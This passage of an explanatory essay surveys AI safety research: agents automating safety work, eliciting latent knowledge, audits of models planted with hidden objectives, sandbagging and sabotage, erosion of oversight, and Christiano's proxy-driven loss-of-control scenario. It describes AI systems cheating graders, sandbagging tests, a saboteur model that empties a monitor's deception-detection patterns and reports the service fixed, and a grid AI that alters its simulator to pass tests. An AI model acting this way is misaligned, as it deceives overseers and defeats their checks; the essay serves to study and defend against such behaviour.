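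The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would thus score 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got a total score of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

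Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains generalized. The top method for each of the ten problems beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers also ran tests with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult situations to provoke misbehavior. They had not used Petri results to choose any of the methods, and the selected methods reduced the targeted behavior in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

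These checks were necessary because when agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. In a side experiment that required unusually novel methods, the winning method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs but worse in the Petri audit.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents because their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after a test. Still, the result suggests that agents can supply useful methods when somebody else has built a good test.

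A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because Opus 4.8 also confirmed the flagged cases and checked the code before each run, and it may have missed tricks that another model would have caught.

### Safety questions without a test

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people already know how to measure. An agent has nothing to optimize against when a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. The researchers also did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

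The overall assessment that concerns Bowkis and colleagues is even harder to check. No benchmark gives the correct probability that a new model is hiding its goals, or shows how far a result from a small model applies to a much more capable one. Success on ten measurable problems is therefore good evidence that agents can do the research Carlsmith considers easiest to check. It is still unknown whether that research would make the rest safe to automate.

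### What logs, fixed plans and replication would catch

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the full logs and code of any study an AI carries out. The agent's software can save these records automatically, so most of the work is in reading them. The records would have exposed the substituted datasets and the unreported attempts, but would have added little to Nguyen's and Africa's main objections, which rested on what was already in the papers. Logs also help only if the agent cannot alter them.

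Researchers can also fix the hypothesis and metrics before they see any results, a practice called *preregistration*. Chen and colleagues made their agents preregister by writing up each method before training. Another monitor compared the text with the code, and nobody could change the text afterwards. Preregistering takes an agent little effort and would have exposed some of the choices in Luo and colleagues' study. In 16 of 40 runs, for instance, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the two metrics it had been told about. But an agent can preregister a bad experiment. In Kirgis and colleagues' repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, yet its experiments were too weak to answer the question.

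Repeating an experiment, preferably with different people or software, is the best protection against luck. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, and a few more runs would show whether such a gain was real. A repeat on the full supplied data would also have exposed The AI Scientist v2's perfect scores. But repeating the personality experiment with the same word counts would probably have given the same questionable result.

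Replicating an experiment is cheap when it takes 30 minutes of training, but expensive when it means repeating days of an agent's work many times. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science as agents produce more ideas. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while their agents cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, one hour of expert review costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent's work.

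A developer could reserve experts' time for the few studies on which a deployment decision depends. But someone has to pick those studies from a very large number, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent picks them, the developer is trusting the agent's judgment about which evidence matters.

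## Searching for a fault that no measurement shows

An AI that produces a flawed result may have information that would reveal the flaw. If people could get it to report that information truthfully, they would not have to think of every possible fault and measure it themselves. Asking the AI is unreliable, since models often don't acknowledge cheating even when a monitor has caught it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how to train a model to answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer.

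### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for Alice, the owner, to run herself. She can see inside the vault only through a camera.

Part of the AI is a *predictor*. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose video they would approve of. But a complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look just as good, so people would approve the plan.

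Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools them all. They also think something has gone wrong if Alice needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will keep showing a diamond, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. Information that a model uses but does not output is called *latent knowledge*. Engineers could add a *reporter*, a second component that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

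They could train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can easily tell what happened. The hope is that it will also answer truthfully in harder cases. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
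- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

| What happened | A person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief swapped it undetectably | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, where both reporters give the same answers. Adding cases like the third would make matters worse, because people would label them "safe" and so reward the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but a direct translator that is always right matches only 990, so training would favor the human simulator.

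### A proposed solution and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a "builder," who proposes a training method, and a "breaker," who looks for a case where it fails. One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows the truth. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool people who are watching, and then records what really happened.

Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

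The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, so training still could not distinguish them. Later, the AI might find a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect no human knows about. Even the careful observer would notice nothing, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

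The builder can then suggest using AI assistants to teach the operator more science. But training a model to make accurate predictions may take much less computing power than training one that can explain to people how it makes them. With similar computing power, the vault's AI could still have knowledge the operator lacks.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case that defeats it, however unlikely, so these counterexamples do not show that the operator's labels would fail in practice. They chose this standard because a method that works on today's AI might fail with little warning on a much more capable one. They also grant that direct translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, in which case ordinary training might produce it.

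In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within a year, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. ARC also held a contest, and its *ELK prize results* gives an honorable mention to a strategy based on pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with a diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A reporter that only simulates a human watching the footage has to answer the same way for both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for a way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which somebody tampers with the cameras.

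The central difficulty was still unresolved in 2026. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarizes a report based on interviews with 25 experts, lists a disagreement about whether models trained to be honest will stay honest in real use. The reporter depends on honesty carrying over in this way from easy cases to hard ones.

### Four reasons to doubt a good safety test

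Without a trustworthy reporter, developers have to judge an AI by testing it. Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes this were like testing cars, where a crash test gives a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. He gives four reasons why it may not be:

- The *Lance Armstrong problem*: if an AI seems less deceptive after a change in training, it may have become more honest or better at deception. Armstrong, the cyclist, looked unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping program.
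- The *King Lear problem*: an AI may behave well while people control it and badly once it has power over them, as Lear's daughters did. Nobody can safely run that test.
- The *lab mice problem*: current AI may lack the abilities that would make later AI dangerous, so studying it may teach researchers only so much, as with medical experiments on mice.
- The *first contact problem*: AI far more capable than people may behave in ways they cannot anticipate, and methods that worked before could fail without any sign.

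The version of Karnofsky's essay on his blog, Cold Takes, adds the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software cheated. The equivalent of a road test for an AI would be a real opportunity to seize power, which would be reckless to give it, and people still understand little of how a model works inside.

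The lab mice problem has eased since he wrote. He said then that few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. The agents in the Hugging Face attack later wrote openly about deceiving their grader. He also suggested training models to deceive so that researchers could study the problem early. Several teams have since planted hidden faults in models to test auditors.

### Audits of models with planted faults

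Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, trained it to conceal this, and asked teams that did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The study also introduced a technique that later audits have used, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when answering as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

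The teams had a real fault to find, so their success does not show how often they would have judged a sound model faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models to test this. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. It matters because developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous abilities.

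In their game, one group prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three were sound but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second group had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it had classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

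Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement was only weak evidence of sandbagging. But an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could train every model this way, which would remove the sandbagging without anyone having to detect it.

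The remedy requires correct answers to train on, which are hard to supply for open-ended work. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue its own goal.

Anthropic got a much better result from an easier audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to make their sabotage hard to detect.

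In one simulated task, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a service that monitored AI outputs and kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the lists of patterns the service used to detect deception and resistance to shutdown. It then reported that the service was fixed, and someone who checked only whether the service was running would not have noticed the missing patterns.

An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each harmless model. The auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always scored individual incidents correctly, but they were too rare to stand out in the overall results. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts show blatant sabotage and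 score 10 for misbehavior, while the rest average 2. The overall average would be 2.08, barely higher than for a harmless model. Bowman found most of the incidents by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's process can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. It is weaker evidence about auditing in general, because Bowman does the same job in the company's real audits and helped write the study. However, the harmless versions made his task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved better, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

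### What automated auditors find

Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat a search once they know the answer, so developers also use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviors, each in four models trained in different ways, and trained all the models not to confess. The behaviors included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

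| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because models often "admitted" to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. Tools that examined or changed internal activity could help with some models, but none matched the best prompt-only tools overall.

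Even when a tool found the right evidence, the auditor did not always recognize the fault. One model grew more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. Another model had learned to pass impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of competitive-programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. More capable auditors may well make fewer of these mistakes.

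Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which is closer to a fault that develops by accident.

### Questioning a weaker copy

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) instead questioned a copy that may be worse at keeping the secret. They recorded how 14 of the secret-keeping models from *AuditBench* answered ordinary chat questions, then trained a "student," the original model without the planted behavior, to imitate those answers.

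Under the most direct of three styles of questioning, the secret-keeping models admitted their behavior in about 22% of answers. Their students admitted it in 65%, measured at the point in training where each student's rate was highest. Training students only on answers that did not visibly show the behavior did not significantly change the students' rates. The student of the increasingly cheerful model described how its cheerfulness grew over a conversation, though it had been trained only on single replies.

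The team hopes this will eventually leave a deceptive model with no good option. If its bad aims pass to a weaker student, the student may reveal them, and if they don't, the developer gets a useful student without them. This remains untested because no existing test model reliably evades audits by strategy. The method's gains were also much smaller when the student came from a different original model.

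The extra confessions also helped an AI auditor that did not know the planted behavior. From three answers to direct questions, it identified at least the topic in 78% of trials with students, compared with 38% for the original secret-keepers. To test whether the method produces false confessions, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on answers from a model with no planted behavior. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, this student seemed to confess in at most 1.5% of its answers to direct questions. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking users' emotional attachment, the rate reached 16.5%, mostly because the model tended to invent a goal when pressed to name one.

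Even so, false alarms could be a serious weakness in a real audit, where most models might be sound. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden fault, and an auditor raises the alarm for 80% of those and for half of the sound ones. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 7.8%

With the losses assumed in the first section, stopping a system is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 9.1%. An overseer could therefore receive a correct alarm and still reasonably leave the system on. If the auditor flagged only 10% of sound models, the probability of a fault after an alarm would be about 30%, and the overseer should stop the system. Reducing false alarms can matter as much as finding more faults.

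### What planted faults leave out

When researchers plant a fault, they know what it is, and the auditor knows there is something to find. In *AuditBench*, a program compared the auditor's ten guesses with the right answer. Outside an experiment, there would be no known answer to compare the guesses with, so somebody would have to investigate each one.

Planted faults may also be unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behavior leaves clear traces in its internal activity, while a fault that emerged gradually might not leave such traces. But the sandbagging models had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might write down its plans, where a monitor could read them.

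An auditor's access also affects what they can find. Many of the models in *AuditBench* had learned their behavior from documents that described it, and an auditor who could search those documents would have had a much easier task. Treutlein and colleagues found that their saboteur models showed little sabotage outside work related to Anthropic, except on some coding tasks that resembled their training. An outside auditor without realistic examples of the company's internal work might have seen mostly normal behavior.

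The methods also work best when the model has some awareness of its own fault. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that could describe their planted behavior, then trained them to conceal it. The health-care algorithm had no such awareness, so even a perfect direct translator would have reported only that costs would be low.

### Whether oversight will become harder

Audits also depend on features of current models that may not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind the interviews mentioned above, concludes that current oversight methods largely work on today's models but are likely to weaken unless developers act, and that newer methods are not ready to replace them. The report draws on those interviews, a review of the research and its own analysis.

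Current methods work partly because models reason in readable text, have a limited ability to game tests, and have internal activity that researchers can partly interpret. The report identifies more than 20 ways such advantages could erode. Some are already eroding, as leading models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. A more drastic change would be a new design that let models reason without writing their reasoning down.

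The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant and how much developers can learn from *honeypots*, controlled situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The report's conclusion is therefore a forecast that depends partly on judgment. For example, the report rates a particular kind of erosion "likely," which means a 55% to 75% probability that it will occur before AI research is fully automated.

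In a personal introduction to the report, lead author Taylor is more relaxed about the present. He thinks people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad and find hidden goals that the AI is aware of. He makes a possible exception for "slop," meaning poor work that passes for good. He says faults a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch.

According to the report's summary, some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the features that oversight depends on. An audit that has become less sensitive still produces clean results. Developers could partly measure this loss of sensitivity by repeating blind audits with planted faults on each new generation of models, though only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

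Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers measure these features and keep the most informative sources of evidence, such as written reasoning, out of training. The sources held back should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. A developer who argues that a model is safe should state which features the argument relies on and whether they will last. If the next model reasons without writing anything down, an argument based on reading its reasoning no longer holds, even if the model passes every test its predecessor passed.

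## Christiano's scenario of a society steered by what it can measure

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, published *What failure looks like* in 2019 as an alternative to the familiar picture of a malicious AI that seizes power by surprise. The essay describes a failure spread across so many systems that auditing one and withdrawing it would change little. In Part I, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure, while people gradually lose the ability to steer it. Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence and may eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

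### From useful measures to lost control

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

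Christiano's argument builds on this difference in five steps, and one of his examples, law enforcement, can illustrate all of them:

1. *Measurable goals gain most.* Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that score well. Police software can thus quickly learn what lowers reported crime.
2. *Institutions adopt proxies.* The city judges its police by reported crime and lets the software make more of the decisions. At first this works, because better patrols prevent crimes.
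3. *People repair the proxies.* The software finds that discouraging complaints also lowers the figure. Officials notice, forbid this and add a survey of victims.
4. *The repair becomes too complex.* Eventually nobody can follow all the ways in which the software affects the figures. The city uses another AI to look for problems, and judges that AI by something measurable too.
5. *Reform meets resistance.* Any serious attempt to change course would worsen the scores that many systems are working to improve, so their combined efforts push against it.

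With invented numbers, the city's records might look like this.

| Stage | Crimes | Reported crimes | Crimes estimated by survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Software improves patrols | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Software discourages complaints | 900 | 270 | 900 |
| City adds the survey to the target | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Software influences survey answers | 1,000 | 250 | 600 |

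In the last row both measures are at their lowest, and crime is back where it started. The first repair worked because the survey was still independent of the software. Once the survey became part of the target, the software could do better on the target by influencing the survey too.

Police have faced this temptation without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first, but it also led to widespread underreporting. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. If both figures were right, and the police had previously recorded every crime, they were now recording only a third. (Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough.)

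### Why people may never agree that something is wrong

Christiano thinks there may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone badly wrong. Many might have a vague sense that something is wrong and support populist reforms, but he expects these to be poorly aimed. Better-informed people would have real grounds for disagreement, because living standards would be rising for a while and the forces taking control away from people would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying.

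In the last row of the table, someone who thinks crime has risen has to argue against two falling statistics. Clarke points out that it is easier to argue that things are going well when the evidence is a clear number, while a critic may have only a feeling that life could be better.

This claim could hold even if most people recognized the problem at some point in their lives, because they might never do so at the same time or agree on what to stop. A company can withdraw a product once a few managers are convinced, whereas a society usually needs far broader agreement to act.

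Some governments might slow AI down anyway. Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily, which would make their caution look like a mistake. AI systems in other countries would also be pursuing measurable goals that include looking prosperous.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's scenario starts with proxies that go wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start instead by asking why economies and governments have served people fairly well until now. They argue that AI could end this even if every system did what its owner wanted.

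People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott, and implicitly because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor. A shop sells Alice coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. States have also had to keep their citizens productive. Even cruel regimes depended on people, so those people had some influence, and regimes that could not meet basic needs were liable to collapse.

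If AI does the work, strikes lose their power and most people no longer get their spending money from wages. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence people have through their work, spending and taxes is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

They expect competition to drive the change. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets a faster AI decide. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over, which makes replacement more likely. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies that gain from AI could spend some of their new wealth influencing politicians and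 public opinion.

In the milder version, *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of economic power. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and workers receive 100, their income rises by two-thirds while their share of the economy falls from 60% to 10%. A government that tracked only wages and growth would see success. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

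The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other jobs. Effects on employment are still modest. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early signs suggest that total employment may not fall, though demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that share ownership or a basic income could keep people comfortable. But a basic income depends on the government still having a reason to pay it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

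### Passive loss of control

Much of this scenario fits what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems without meaningful oversight, because the systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee or because people have little incentive to try. Researchers have paid most attention to unintended cases of *active* loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the delegation in passive cases to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions.

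Official definitions fit passive cases less well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." In Christiano's city, officials might keep that ability for each model, since any one of them would stop when told to, but they would lose the ability to change where the whole arrangement is heading.

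The 2026 edition of the safety report comes closer. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible." A society that could turn its AI systems off only by wrecking its economy might meet the "extremely costly" condition.

Whether such a society is in trouble depends on whether harm accumulates, whether it goes unrecognized and whether it becomes irreversible. These questions need separate answers, as climate change shows. Scientists reached a consensus in the 1990s that humans were causing it, but the harm continued to grow and some of it is now irreversible.

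### Whether harm accumulates

History is somewhat reassuring here, because people tend to try a new method on everything, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

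But Dantzig only received advice, and anyone could see that it was absurd. A system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone reviews its decision, and its errors may look reasonable.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report a broader historical objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and optimized them harder, yet life has kept improving. This is good evidence against any simple rule that optimizing proxies harder makes people worse off.

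In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that economists have already studied Christiano's problem. In economics, an *agent* is anyone who works on behalf of someone else, the *principal*. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may be able to keep some extra benefit, called an *agency rent*, and the principal may get less of what she wants.

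Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work. If an agent's work is worth 100 and the principal loses 10 through imperfect control, then she should lose about 20 on work worth 200, and her net gain doubles from 90 to 180. For better AI to make people worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports this, although its models usually assume perfectly rational agents. He gives the example of a 12-year-old monarch who needs advisers and is not obviously better off with stupid ones.

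When Carlier and Davidson asked, Christiano said his scenario did not need unusually large agency rents. He thinks AI will probably make people richer in absolute terms, much as China's rise makes Americans richer, unless there is a conflict. In his scenario, people lose because AI systems collect ordinary rents, gain influence and later use it to shape the future around aims that people don't share. Economic models of agency measure how much an agent can keep, but not what it does with that wealth.

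Carlier and Davidson also found that principal-agent models rarely resemble the case in dispute. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal is worse at reasoning than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Hanson replied in the comments that anyone can dismiss any theory by calling its models limited, and that people who think AI is radically different still have to show why.

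Hanson is more convincing than Christiano if the claim is that ordinary problems of delegation will leave people poor. His objection is weaker against Christiano's clarified claim, which is about people's share of influence. Carlier and Davidson say they aren't entirely sure why people should care about their share of influence over the future rather than how much they have in total. They suggest that the share matters because resources are finite, so a smaller share eventually means less total influence.

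Clarke thinks the essay is unclear about how bad the outcome would be. His possibilities range from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people correct the proxies well enough to keep much of what they value and lose only the chance to use all of the universe's resources. He thinks Christiano meant something in between, a world better than today's in which human values are one force among many and people can use just 1% of those resources. So people who agree about what AI will do could still disagree about whether harm is accumulating.

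### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who also wrote the paper about rewarding a stepping stone, make a stronger mathematical claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the AI achieves them.

The researchers define catastrophe by comparing the AI's results with two benchmarks. V₀ is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still scores roughly V₀, since it is useless but harmless. V̄ is the average true value that results when a very capable AI optimizes the best objective someone could choose without such information. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because the AI would competently rearrange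 the world for no good reason. They count an average result as a catastrophe if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the two benchmarks.

To reach the threshold, the AI's objective has to contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value behind V̄. D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and it grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. A capable AI has some chance of being able to bring about each possible outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p reflects the need for backup plans, since the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible and so has to identify many safe ones.

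To illustrate the problem, Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the AI raises the limits. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The score improves while the danger of a serious blackout grows. An engineer who spotted these tricks could forbid them, but the researchers think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

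How much information the theorem requires depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. But the researchers suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

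The proof also relies on several conditions:

- The designer sets the objective before the AI learns about its environment, and never updates it.
- The AI knows the environment and finds the policy with the best possible score.
- What people want is independent of what the AI can achieve.
- The value of one outcome says nothing about the value of any other.

The last condition is especially unrealistic, because someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. In a second theorem, the researchers allow groups of outcomes to have equal value and obtain a bound of the same form. They argue that the bound could still be very large, but leave other kinds of generalization to later work.

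A third, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on V₀ if the AI's ability to optimize it is limited by the right amount. In the model of incomplete objectives discussed earlier for news feeds, optimization likewise helps at first but does harm if it continues too long.

The theorem supports the idea that an unrepaired proxy becomes dangerous when a capable enough AI optimizes it. It does not address when this would happen or whether anyone would notice, and it does not establish Christiano's scenario, in which people keep repairing their proxies. Marklund and colleagues consider continual updating a possible remedy but leave open when it would work. They also leave open whether systems that stop learning before release, as many current ones do, are safe.

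### Whether harm goes unrecognized

One reason to expect people to recognize the problem is that they would catch faulty systems in ordinary use. An AI that puts a proxy ahead of its users' interests will probably do so in small matters first, and people who see this will not trust it with larger ones. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

This works when users can see the fault and connect it to the system. The health-care algorithm was in ordinary use for at least six years, and doctors who handled its recommendations every day did not correct its bias. Long use can increase misplaced trust, because each year without a visible failure looks like more evidence that the system is sound.

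Christiano also argues in Part II that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to address the larger problem. Small failures are still worth fixing, but a run of successful repairs is weak evidence that the next, larger failure will be just as easy to catch.

Clarke worries that AI systems will be harder to inspect than the institutions they replace. People eventually discovered the manipulation of CompStat, partly because they can make some sense of what others in an institution are doing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if AI replaces people one at a time, investigators may find the AI easier to examine than a human mind. Clarke accepted this, but suspected that competition would push companies towards new structures that nobody understands well.

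The Hugging Face attack gives some support to Shah, because investigators learned a good deal from what the agents had written. But they were explaining a break-in that everyone agreed was wrong. In Christiano's scenario, investigators would first have to persuade people that there was something to investigate.

### Whether harm becomes irreversible

Clarke's main criticism is that Part I does not explain why people could not eventually turn back. AI does not directly cause human extinction in the scenario, so he thinks the scenario is an existential risk by itself only if people become permanently stuck in a worse world than they could have had. He proposes five mechanisms that could trap them.

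| Mechanism | How it could prevent a repair | Clarke's example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who abandons a proxy falls behind | Police keep biased software because it helps them meet crime targets cheaply |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems oppose new rules | Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 |
| Ambiguity | Good figures keep people from agreeing that there is a problem | People still argue about whether capitalism is good in the long run |
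| Dependency | Society cannot function without the systems and loses the skills to replace them | Giving up electricity would badly destabilize society |
| Opposition | AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores | Feeds may make users' views more extreme, and so easier to predict |

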